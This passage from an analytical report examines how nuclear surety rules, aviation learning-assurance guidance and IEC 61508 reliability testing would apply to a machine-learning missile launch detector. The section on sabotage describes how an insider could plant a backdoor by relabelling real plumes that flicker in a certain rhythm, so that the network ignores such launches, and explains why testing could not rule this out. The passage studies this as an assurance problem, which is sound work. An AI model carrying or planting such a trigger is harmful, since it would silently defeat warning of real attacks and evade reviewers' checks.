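A programme that can't meet a rule can apply for a deviation. The *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (Department of the Air Force, 2020) accepts full compliance with the design criteria as adequate rigour and requires no further risk measures. A programme that relies on alternative measures must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment. For a learned detector, this would require an estimate of how often it errs, which none of the clauses in the table requires. Assessors would also need a new severity scale, because the existing one runs from damage to a nuclear weapon up to a full nuclear detonation and has no entry for a false warning.

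### Searching for sabotage

The strictest review is Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), which applies to software that starts, alters or validates a Critical Signal. Reviewers doing the manual's other reviews assume that any faults are honest mistakes, but an NSCCA team also looks for sabotage and must verify that the software performs its authorised functions "and nothing else".

The team must be independent of the developers in its management, funding and technical work, and can't belong to the same company. The developers may not hire a former team member onto the same project for at least three years. The team writes its own tests and keeps them secret, and its fault reports must not reveal which test found the fault. If a fault looks like sabotage, the team reports it directly to the Air Force's safety office.

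These arrangements would suit a learned detector well, because developers can't easily train it towards tests they never see. Dmitriev and colleagues, by contrast, could train their airport sign detector towards its tests.

It is less clear what an NSCCA team could find in the weights. The team could confirm that the weights it tested are the ones in service, and could search the training data for signs of tampering, such as real launches from one missile base that someone had relabelled as glare.

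A hidden trigger would be much harder to find. An insider could add a few hundred recordings of real plumes that flicker in a particular rhythm and label them all as false. The network might then learn to ignore any missile whose plume flickers this way and work normally on everything else. The trigger would have no separate branch in the code, because the behaviour could be spread over thousands of weights that look like all the others.

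The team could add small patterns to recorded launches and watch for sudden drops in the score. A pattern that triggered such a drop would be strong evidence of a fault or sabotage, but finding none would be weak evidence of safety, because there are far more possible patterns than the team could test. NSCCA could therefore catch some tampering, though testing alone could not establish that the detector does "nothing else".

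### When doing nothing is safe

The rules also rely on an idle weapon usually being safe, which isn't true of an idle warning system. If a crew orders a launch and the software fails to pass the signal on, the Department of the Air Force treats this as a reliability problem and not generally a safety one. After an unrecoverable fault, the software must stop all Critical Signals and return to a safe state. Speed is a safety concern only when someone is trying to make the weapon safe.

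A warning system has no such state. If a detector goes silent after a fault, it misses any launch that happens before someone repairs it. If it reports a launch whenever the evidence is uncertain, it produces false alarms. Under the manual's current definitions, a false alarm would count as a safety failure, while a missed detection or late warning would count only as a reliability problem.

That ranking conflicts with Strategic Command's requirement for timely and continuous warning, though some people might accept it because a false alarm could start a nuclear war, while US submarines could still retaliate after a missed attack. Some nuclear surety rules also treat inaction as a harm. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires protection against "denial of authorized use", though this refers to weapons failing to work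 when properly ordered rather than to warnings failing to arrive.

### An authorised launch on a false warning

Suppose a learned detector mistakes sunlight on cloud for a large attack, and the software combining the sensor data wrongly shows that radar has confirmed it. NORAD's commander judges that North America is under attack, and the president orders retaliation. The order carries valid codes, so the crews who check it unlock their missiles and turn their keys. The launch software works as the Air Force certified it to work.

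This launch would break none of the four surety standards. Every Critical Signal began with human intent. The second standard permits a launch directed by competent authority, and the Department of Defense names the president as the sole authority for using nuclear weapons. The department's definition of deliberate unauthorised use covers detonations the president has not authorised, but here the president authorised all of them.

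The omission is reasonable in rules for weapons. Weapon engineers cannot certify a president's judgement, and a missile that checked the reasons for a valid order could refuse it. But the rules therefore treat risk very unevenly. The Department of the Air Force requires the chance that faults cause an inadvertent programmed launch to be below one in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime, while the same table marks authorisation "Not applicable". For aircraft, evaluators must assume that someone has already activated the authorisation device. This is cautious, because the other safeguards must then be good enough without it, but it also means that the calculation begins after the decision to authorise.

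For a force of 400 missiles, the limit on inadvertent launches adds up to a chance of about 4 in 10 billion. This calculation excludes the chance that a false warning would lead a president to order a launch. If that chance were only one in a million over the same period, it would be 2,500 times larger than the limit for the whole force.

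## How aviation guidance extends certification to machine learning

Neither DO-178C nor the nuclear surety rules give an assessor a good way to review millions of weights. Aviation regulators and companies have been working on one since 2019. Their approach, called learning assurance, moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the training data, the training process and tests of the finished network.

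The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published the most detailed guidance. Developers must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, according to the EASA definition quoted by aerospace engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The component must then meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", work on inputs that were not in its training data (generalisation) and tolerate small disturbances (robustness).

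The aviation guidance's wording on performance allows for a network that is sometimes wrong, so developers don't have to argue that their software is probably perfect. A missile warning authority would still have to set permitted error rates, which Strategic Command's published requirements lack.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, then up the other side from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight software, joined two Vs into a W for machine learning. The first V ends with a verified trained network, and the second ends with that network verified on the computer that will run it. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) set out the steps in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*. For a launch detector,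 they would look roughly like this:

| Step | Example | Record in place of a code trace |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Set permitted rates of false alarms and missed detections | A measurable target for each system requirement |
| Operating conditions | List the missiles, weather, sun angles and sensor states to cover | Which conditions each requirement covers |
| Data requirements | Ask for 50 launches seen through thick cloud | The amount and quality of data for each condition |
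| Data collection | Gather and label recordings | The origin, label and processing of each recording |
| Training | Choose a design and fit the weights | The data, settings and software behind each version |
| Verification of the trained network | Run it on launches it has never seen | Results for each requirement and condition |
| Conversion | Adapt it to the warning centre's computers | Every change and its effect on the answers |
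| Verification on the target hardware | Repeat the tests and measure the speed | Results from the exact version in use |

The list of operating conditions is the operational design domain (ODD). The certificate applies only inside the ODD, because the evidence supports the network's performance only under those conditions.

Data requirements fill much of the role in machine learning that low-level requirements fill for ordinary code. In an example for the FAA, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) gives a low-level requirement that the training data include all known, non-hostile input variations that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. This requirement specifies what the data team must collect, rather than what a programmer must write, as a conventional low-level requirement would.

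Developers need three separate data sets: one to fit the weights, one to compare candidate networks, and one to test the final choice. They should divide the data by launch rather than by frame. If a satellite records 30 frames of each launch and the developers shuffle all the frames before dividing them, most launches will appear in all three sets, and the network can do well on the test by recognising launches from its training data. Cima and colleagues also warn that testing several networks on the final set can invalidate the result unless the developers control this carefully. Finally, independent reviewers check whether the developers used the data sets correctly throughout and whether the data match the requirements.

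Conversion can change a network's outputs even without retraining. If engineers store scores between 0 and 1 as 8-bit numbers to make the detector faster, neighbouring values are about 0.004 apart, so a score of 0.501 might round down to 0.498 and miss a threshold of 0.5. Engineers therefore have to repeat the accuracy tests on the final hardware, as well as check speed and memory use.

EASA also wants explanations that suit the people using them. An engineer might study a heat map of the pixels that most affected a score, while an operator needs to know quickly why an alert appeared. If developers can't fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures. Explanations help people find faults, but they don't restore the link between a requirement and a weight.

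### What the guidance excludes, and its status in late 2026

A joint SAE International and EUROCAE group is turning learning assurance into an industry standard, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the draft covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and requires the weights to stay fixed in use. It therefore excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, and networks that keep learning in service. A launch detector trained on labelled tracks and then frozen would be eligible.

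A missile warning system's severity level might be too high for the first issue of the guidance, which stops at DAL C for aircraft and Assurance Level 3 for ground systems. Developers can't use it if their hazard assessment gives a stricter level. If a warning authority rated a false report of a mass attack as catastrophic, the system would be two levels above the limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the group has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA will also initially accept only applications in which the learned components are below level B, and it does not lower a network's level simply because the network is part of a larger system. The latter rule could weaken the case for Dmitriev and colleagues' airport sign detector, which combines two level D networks to reach level C.

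The standard, ED-324, is also late. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the group then aimed to publish in June 2026. The group's EUROCAE web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Its supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

EASA is writing regulations in parallel. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for AI that assists people or works with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A further proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) said it was expected in 2026.

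EASA's technical guidance goes further than its proposed rules. The June 2026 draft of the guidance covers reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and facts (EASA, 2026). It also discusses "advanced automation", in which the human user may be absent. A launch detector that showed tracks to an operator would be in EASA's lowest level of AI that affects decisions, while one that sent warnings by itself could be in the highest.

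The FAA has chosen to gain experience from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers can assure each version of a learned system before release, but the FAA still treats learning systems as a research topic. The roadmap recommends starting with low-risk uses and agreeing on evidence case by case.

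According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks ED-324 emphasises the development process too much and the finished product too little. The agency wants measured evidence about a trained network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and its behaviour outside the ODD. SAE International and EUROCAE describe their draft as performance-based, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. The FAA's point is a good one for missile warning, because records of careful development don't show how often a detector errs.

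### Judging the product by three properties

The FAA has also paid for work on a rival approach called the Overarching Properties. An applicant would not have to follow a set list of development steps, but would have to argue that the product has three properties. Daw and Holloway give the wording in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, which amounts to the following:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete compared with what its stakeholders need.
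- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

A launch detector would fail on intent if its description omitted submarine-launched missiles. It would fail on correctness if the description included those missiles but the detector missed them. It would fail on innocuity if it had learned to give lower scores to launches at weekends because few tests took place then.

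Some engineers consider the properties too abstract to be practical. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction lets applicants use evidence that older standards do not provide for, and they list more than a dozen case studies. One is a battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power, which Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) examined for the FAA in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*. Its neural networks estimate the battery's charge and condition to avoid unnecessary maintenance, so a failure would have only minor effects. The researchers trained the networks on public data about lithium-ion batteries.

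Paul and colleagues think this case showed that their approach is viable. Daw and Holloway, more cautiously, report that the study established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness, because the data were not representative enough. They still count this as a success for the method, since it exposed the gap. The gap would be harder to close for a launch detector, because developers can't collect more examples of nuclear attacks the way a laboratory can run down more batteries under whatever conditions it chooses.

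The 2026 study examines a much harder case, a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after landing. Three cameras each feed a neural network, and a flight management computer combines the outputs. A filter should reject any image unlike the training data. A network may still produce a wrong output for an ordinary image it has never seen, so the flight management computer must also signal a failure if all three inputs disagree for ten cycles in a row.

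That protects against the three networks giving different wrong answers, but not against a common-cause failure that makes them all agree on the wrong position. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove that engineers have identified every failure condition. The argument for innocuity depends on identifying those conditions, so although the properties organise the evidence well, engineers still need to know how the network can fail.

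### What trials and approvals have achieved

EASA and Daedalean developed the W-shaped process through two joint projects. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a network that uses camera images to guide a landing aircraft. They studied how to assess how well a network generalises and how to include its errors in a safety assessment. The second project ended in May 2021 and used a network that spots other aircraft. In it, they studied converting the network to run on flight hardware, explainability, and monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs during flight. The main result was a process for use in later guidance rather than a certified product.

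A later EASA research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for practical ways to assess whether data are complete and representative, whether a model generalises, and whether it is robust. The process had left these difficult to assess, and EASA (2026) describes them as central to making AI assurance practicable.

Real products have started with less critical functions. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, trained a small network to recommend cruising altitudes in place of a slower conventional algorithm. The pilot can ignore its advice, so the network is level D. Collins gave the FAA details of the network's design, ODD, training data and test results, and the two agreed on a method for showing compliance. The agreement covers only the method of certification and is not evidence of safe service.

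In December 2025, Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, approved a more visible system, which uses frozen neural networks to warn Embraer pilots that an aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. ANAC issued a special condition for the technology. The system can't control the aircraft, and ANAC's announcement doesn't give its DAL. In July 2026, EASA approved an ANAC-certified runway overrun system for Embraer's E2, according to AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026). This is probably the same system, although AIN mentions only "predictive algorithms", not neural networks.

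Daedalean's traffic detector has taken longer. Avionics News (2023) described it as level C, and Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported hopes of approval by early 2025. It seems not to have been approved by late 2026. Bas Gouverneur of Daedalean told Scerri in 2025 that certification had been "the big unsolved debate in aviation" but that the company had now developed a way to do it with EASA and the FAA.

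The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is less satisfied. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argues that systems are unsuitable if people can't understand or track their processing and decisions, and that the label "AI" doesn't justify less control. An FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), also concludes that safety-critical uses still need significant advances in assurance. Gouverneur may be right about advisory systems at levels C and D, but the approvals so far are weak evidence for anything more critical.

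### Why generalisation bounds are usually too loose

EASA's guidance calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", meaning mathematical limits on how much worse a network could perform on new data than on its training data. One of the simplest bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of independent training examples and N is the number of different networks that training could have produced. N matters because an algorithm that can choose among more networks is more likely to find one that fits the examples by luck.

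Paul and colleagues' runway network is tiny by modern standards, with an input image of 8 by 16 pixels and about 2,290 weights. If each weight is a 32-bit number, N is 2 to the power of 73,280. The researchers had 179,327 training images. Suppose an error means misjudging the aircraft's position by more than some set distance, and set δ at 5 percent. The square root is then about 0.38, so the bound allows a network that was wrong on 1 percent of its training images to be wrong on up to 39 percent of new ones. Reducing the margin to 1 percentage point would take about 254 million images.

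With a million weights and the same images, the margin would be 786 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 percent. The images are also less informative than the formula assumes, because the simulator took one every second and consecutive frames look alike.

Tighter bounds exist, for example for networks that engineers can compress without changing their outputs much. But a requirement of one error in 100,000 needs a margin almost 40,000 times smaller than the one for this tiny network. Testing a finished network on fresh data gives a much smaller margin, because N is then 1. With the 26,396 test images, the margin is below 1 percentage point, which is still far too large for such a requirement.

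Even a very tight bound would apply only if future inputs came from the same source as the examples. Paul and colleagues compared networks trained under different lighting, using a combined squared error for position and heading:

| Training images | Error in the afternoon | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning, afternoon, overcast and night | 3.7 | 15.7 |

The afternoon network's error was about 21 times larger at night, and no one could have predicted this from the afternoon data. Adding data from other conditions, including more than 45,000 night images, greatly reduced the night error, but it was still about four times the afternoon figure. A mass attack would be a similarly unfamiliar condition for a launch detector, and there are no recordings of one to add to its training data.

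### A launch detector and the attack nobody has recorded

A strategic warning detector has to work during a mass attack, so its ODD must include one. Hundreds of missiles might rise within minutes from silos, vehicles and submarines, while the attacker jams some sensors and destroys others. The available data cover some of this much better than the rest:

| Data requirement | Best source | How far it can be met |
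|---|---|---|
| Harmless backgrounds, such as glare and aurora | Satellite archives | Largely, except for very rare events |
| Plumes of existing missiles | Test launches | Partly: tests may use few sites and flight paths |
| Large rockets in varied weather | Space launches | Partly: they may climb and burn differently from missiles |
| New or secret missiles | Simulation | Poorly until someone observes a launch |
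| Hundreds of simultaneous launches | Simulation | No real recording to check against |
| Attack during jamming, sensor damage or nuclear explosions | Simulation and tests of individual effects | No real recording of the combination |

Even the rows marked "partly" leave large gaps. Suppose the ODD includes five missile types, four kinds of cloud, four sun angles and three flight paths, which makes 240 combinations. With recordings of 100 launches, at least 140 combinations have no example. Engineers could combine a plume recorded in clear weather with clouds from another day, but they would then rely on their model of how cloud changes the plume.

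Simulating a mass attack relies on much larger assumptions. A developer could overlay 200 recorded plumes on one scene and check each plume's brightness against real launches. That check would not show whether the sensor saturates, whether the tracking software merges nearby plumes or whether smoke from one launch hides another. If the same simulator produces both the training data and the test data, its mistakes will be in both, and the detector will pass despite them. A second simulator from another team would help, although both teams might make the same wrong guess about an event that neither has seen.

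If a detector's misses are independent, a mass attack should be easier to detect than a single missile. A detector that misses 10 percent of missiles will still report about 180 out of 200, which is enough to show that an attack is under way, so it doesn't need to be nearly perfect on each track. But misses may not be independent, because one unfamiliar condition could affect every track at once. Leaders may also need to know how large the attack is.

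If hundreds of bright tracks have appeared at once in the archives only because of sunlight or a faulty sensor, a network that sees the whole scene may learn that many tracks mean a false alarm. It would do very well on every archived test and then reject a real mass attack. Developers could prevent this particular error by having the network score one track at a time and leaving the counting to handwritten code. This would also narrow the network's ODD, so test launches would cover it better, though the recorded data would still lack overlapping plumes.

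Another option is to leave mass attacks out of the network's ODD and use an input filter to detect unfamiliar scenes, as in Paul and colleagues' runway design. Their filter stops the network from producing an answer, but a warning system would have to pass the scene to handwritten software or to operators. That fallback would need its own evidence. The learned detector could reduce false tracks on ordinary days but would contribute nothing during a mass attack, which is the event the system is built to report.

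Military users would also have to extend the guidance to cover hostile inputs and information security, because an attacker can choose conditions that the detector's developers never recorded. Paul and colleagues' training-data requirement excludes hostile inputs, and the first issue of ED-324 leaves out information security. Paul and colleagues' hazard assessment, however, already allows severity terms from MIL-STD-882, the US military's system safety standard. Daw and Holloway also think it would be easy to adapt the few parts of the Overarching Properties that are specific to aviation, such as a definition of failure that mentions only aircraft and their occupants.

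## Safety integrity levels and the limits of statistical testing

Aviation guidance allows a learned component to make mistakes at a stated rate, but someone has to choose that rate and show that the component achieves it. IEC 61508 seems a natural place to look for a rate because it sets numerical targets for safety functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard in 1998 and issued the current edition in 2010. The railway, car and nuclear industries have their own standards based on it.

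### From a hazard to a level

Engineers start with equipment that could cause harm, such as a chemical reactor, and list the hazardous events, such as pressure rising until the vessel bursts. If the ordinary controls don't make a burst unlikely enough, the engineers add a safety function, which detects the danger and brings the equipment to a safe state, in this case by shutting the reactor down when the pressure passes a limit. According to the *IEC61508 Guide*, engineers use the hazard analysis to determine what the function must do and a risk assessment to determine how reliably it must do it.

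The required reliability determines the SIL. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text, gives these bands:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The middle column applies to functions needed less than once a year on average. The right-hand column applies to functions that act more often or run continuously. If the reactor's pressure rises dangerously once a year and the shutdown fails 5 times in 1,000, the vessel bursts about once every 200 years. That failure rate puts the shutdown function in the SIL 2 band. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions are rated SIL 4.

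### What a SIL means for software

For random hardware failures, engineers can calculate whether a function is in its band. Suppose a shutdown valve jams at a rate λ of once per million hours, and technicians find jams only by testing the valve every T hours. A jam then goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the probability that the valve is jammed when needed is about λT/2. This is 0.0044 with yearly tests, which is in the SIL 2 band, and 0.0004 with monthly tests, which is in the SIL 3 band.

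This calculation doesn't work for software, because software faults are present from the start and don't develop between tests. IEC 61508 therefore deals with systematic failures by prescribing techniques, and the list gets stricter as the SIL rises. For example, Lundteigen's table shows that a strongly typed programming language is highly recommended at every level, but automatic checks for error-prone code are highly recommended only at SIL 3 and 4.

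An assessor's checklist from The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, includes a validation plan with a revision number, a design that other people can understand, and records of reviews. An independent person may review the validation plan at SIL 1, but an independent department is needed at SIL 2 and an independent organisation at SIL 3 and 4. Developers may choose statistical or analytical methods for validation.

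A SIL 3 certificate for software therefore means that the developers worked in a way that engineers consider good enough for SIL 3, not that anyone measured fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. Lundteigen explains that the failure probability is used in reliability calculations, while the SIL determines how much rigour engineers should apply. Decades of experience with conventional software give some reason to expect that more rigour means fewer failures. There is no comparable experience with learned detectors, and most of the prescribed techniques would apply only to the code that runs the network.

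### The entry on artificial intelligence

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" in a table of design techniques. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip company, reports that the 2010 edition does not recommend the technique above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. Developers can still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they justify it and the assessor agrees.

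The entry is also limited to fault correction, meaning software that responds when part of a system goes wrong, whereas a learned detector classifies sensor data. Lundteigen goes further than the entry, writing that the current edition "does not permit" AI at all, and her reasons are more persuasive than the entry is. Part 3 aims for a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour, and she thinks all four are hard to achieve with a trained system.

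Other bodies have reached similar conclusions. The IET, a British engineering institution, published the guidance *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) with funding from the UK defence laboratory Dstl. The guidance concludes that AI methods differ so much from the recommended ones that developers need alternative safety arguments. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a railway working group plans to amend the industry's software standard to acknowledge AI's potential, but only "in non-safety-critical areas".

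### Missile warning on the SIL scale

A warning authority that wanted to use the numbers alone could treat a missed attack as a failure on demand. A nuclear attack is a very rare demand, so the middle column of the SIL table would apply. The right-hand column suits false alarms better because they can happen at any hour.

An ordinary IEC 61508 project would treat the two errors differently. If a reactor's safety function shuts it down needlessly, the company loses production but nobody gets hurt, so engineers class this as a safe failure. A warning authority would have to define the avoidance of false alarms as a separate safety function with its own SIL. Both functions would depend on the detector's threshold, so adjusting it to improve one would worsen the other.

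The authority would also have to define what counts as a demand. Suppose satellites see 200 launches a year, nearly all of them tests and space launches, and the detector misses one. If only an attack counts as a demand, and the detector would miss attacking missiles at the same rate, its failure probability is 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. If every launch counts, demands occur far more than once a year, so the hourly column applies. One miss a year is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 11 times the limit even for SIL 1. The first definition is more sensible, since missing a weather satellite's launch harms no one, but under it nearly all the evidence comes from events that aren't demands.

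### How many launches and how many years

Suppose the true probability of missing a launch is p. The chance that the detector catches n launches in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 in 100, testers need enough launches that a detector with p = 0.01 would get through them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 launches without a miss. For false alarms at a constant rate r, the chance of none in time t is e⁻ʳᵗ, which falls to 5 percent when t is about 3/r. The same calculations for the upper limit of each SIL band give:

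| SIL | Miss probability below | Launches needed, none missed | False alarms rarer than | Years needed, no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | One in 11 years | 34 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | One in 114 years | 342 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | One in 1,141 years | 3,417 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | One in 11,408 years | 34,175 |

A rate of one false alarm per century is about 1.1 in a million per hour, which is in the band for SIL 1, the least strict level. At that rate, there would still be a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in any decade. Demonstrating the rate would take about 300 years of operation without a false alarm.

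Testers can replay archived recordings faster than real time, but they soon run out of recordings. Twenty years of recordings with no false alarm would support a claim of at most one false alarm in about seven years. Counting each satellite separately doesn't help. Five satellites would supply 100 satellite-years of data, but each could have only one false alarm in 500 years if the whole network were to be kept to one a century.

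Treating each false track as a trial, instead of each year, gives testers many more trials but proportionally lowers the error rate allowed per trial. Reim's figure of 1,200 false alarms per real launch would mean 240,000 false tracks a year if there were 200 launches. A detector that correctly rejected 30,000 archived false tracks would have shown an error rate below 1 in 10,000, which could still mean 24 false reports a year. To limit false reports to one a century without help from later checks, the detector could pass only 1 false track in 24 million. Testers would need about 72 million false tracks to show this, which is again 300 years' worth.

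These are also the smallest possible tests, because they allow no failures. If testers accept one miss, they need 473 launches instead of 299 to support the same claim of 1 in 100. Under the 299-launch test, even a detector that misses only 1 launch in 1,000 has a 26 percent chance of missing at least one and failing.

### What these numbers assume

The formulas treat each launch as an independent trial. If testers take 30 recorded launches and make ten versions of each with slightly different clouds, they have 300 test cases but perhaps little more than 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 10, while 300 independent trials would be needed to support 1 in 100.

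The trials must also include the kinds of events the detector would face in real use, in roughly the same proportions. Nobody has recordings of a mass attack, so a test on 299 peacetime launches does not measure how the detector would perform during one.

The software must also stay the same, because each retraining produces a new detector and, strictly speaking, resets the count to zero. If Northrop Grumman retrained its filter every time a country fielded a new missile, no version would accumulate 300 years, or even 30. The count also restarts when testers find a miss and the developers fix it, because the earlier successes belong to the old version.

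Finally, someone has to know the right answer for every trial. This is easy for an announced space launch. But if both the detector and the existing system missed a secret missile test, the launch would not be in the archive, and the measured miss rate would be too low.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined the aircraft target of about one failure in a billion hours in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and a test has to run several times that long to give reasonable confidence. Even testing 10,000 copies at once would take decades.

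Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to record how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults and extrapolate the trend, but this also needs far too much test time to reach such low rates. The other is to run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. Programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours would very rarely fail together if their failures were independent, but experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Confirming independence at such low rates would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

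Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the assessor begins with no opinion, in the sense that every rate seems equally likely, then after t hours without a failure:

P(no failure in the next s hours) = t / (t + s)

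After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten without one is only 50 percent, and the chance of another hundred is 9 percent. To claim much more than this, an assessor must have had other reasons to believe it before the test.

A missile warning system doesn't need to meet the aircraft target of one failure in a billion hours. Testing may well be able to show that it misses no more than 1 in 100 launches of familiar types. But testing can't show that it meets its false-alarm target, even if that target is one false alarm a century, which is about 1,000 times less demanding than the aircraft target.

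### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The standard reply is that assessors have evidence besides test results, such as how developers wrote the software, who reviewed it and which faults the reviews found. Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and others at City, University of London developed conservative Bayesian inference to combine this evidence with test results. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can justify. The method then calculates the result for the worst case consistent with those beliefs, so it doesn't depend on unstated optimistic assumptions.

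Suppose reviews make an assessor 90 percent confident that a program has no dangerous faults. After ten years without a failure, the chance of another ten is at least 97 percent, whatever the failure rate would be if the program did have a fault. That is far above Littlewood and Strigini's 50 percent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses this approach to explain how conventional assurance can justify more confidence than tests alone, and develops Rushby's earlier point that aircraft certifiers rely on software probably being perfect.

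No one could honestly be 90 percent confident that a learned detector is perfect. With no confidence in perfection, the guaranteed chance of another ten good years falls to zero. But the assessor could start from a weaker belief, such as being 90 percent confident that the detector misses no more than 1 launch in 1,000. Let θ be that confidence, ε the 1 in 1,000, and p* the 1 in 100 that the authority wants to establish. After n launches without a miss, the confidence that the miss probability is at most p* is at least:

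θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ]

The number of launches needed to reach 95 percent depends strongly on θ:

| Earlier confidence in 1 in 1,000 | Launches needed, none missed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 326 |
| 80 percent | 173 |
| 90 percent | 83 |

An assessor with strong earlier evidence needs 83 launches instead of 299. One with weak evidence needs slightly more than 299, because the method assumes the worst about the other half of the probability.

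The 90 percent would be hard to justify. Learning assurance produces records of the data, the training and the reviews, but no one has followed enough certified networks in service to know how often networks with such records have a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. If the assessor is wrong, the shorter test offers little protection. A detector that misses 1 launch in 50 would detect all 83 launches in the shorter test about 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent for all 299 in the longer one.

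A low false alarm rate is hard to demonstrate even with good earlier evidence. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the rate is at most one false alarm per 1,000 years would still need 83 years of operation without a false alarm to be 95 percent confident that it is at most one per century.

Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss bootstrapping, in which confidence in a system grows in stages. Early flights expose few people for a short time, so modest confidence is enough to begin, and each safe period helps to justify a longer one. A warning centre could do something similar by running a learned detector beside the existing software for several years without acting on the detector's reports. This would provide evidence about false alarms at no risk. It would provide much less evidence about missed attacks, because the detector would see only peacetime launches.

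### Sorting AI by technology and use

Standards writers have meanwhile tried to work out which uses of AI an assessor could accept at all. Their main result so far is a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It offers guidance, not requirements, and proposes an example scheme that asks what the AI does and how well engineers can assure it. The usage levels could apply to missile warning as follows:

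| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, can make decisions automatically | A detector that reports launches by itself |
| A2 | In the safety system, cannot make decisions automatically | A check for faulty sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that proposes handwritten detection rules |
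| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to design an operator's display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An extra list that ranks tracks by urgency |
| D | Isolated from the safety function | Analysis of old launches on a separate computer |

The classification of Northrop Grumman's filter depends on whether it removes tracks before operators see them. If operators see every track and the filter only labels them, it might be A2. If it silently deletes tracks that it scores as clearly false, it makes decisions automatically and belongs in A1.

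The technology is also assigned to one of three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They only partly cover Class II, but engineers can identify extra methods to cover the rest. Nobody knows a suitable set of methods for Class III. The code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while a deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

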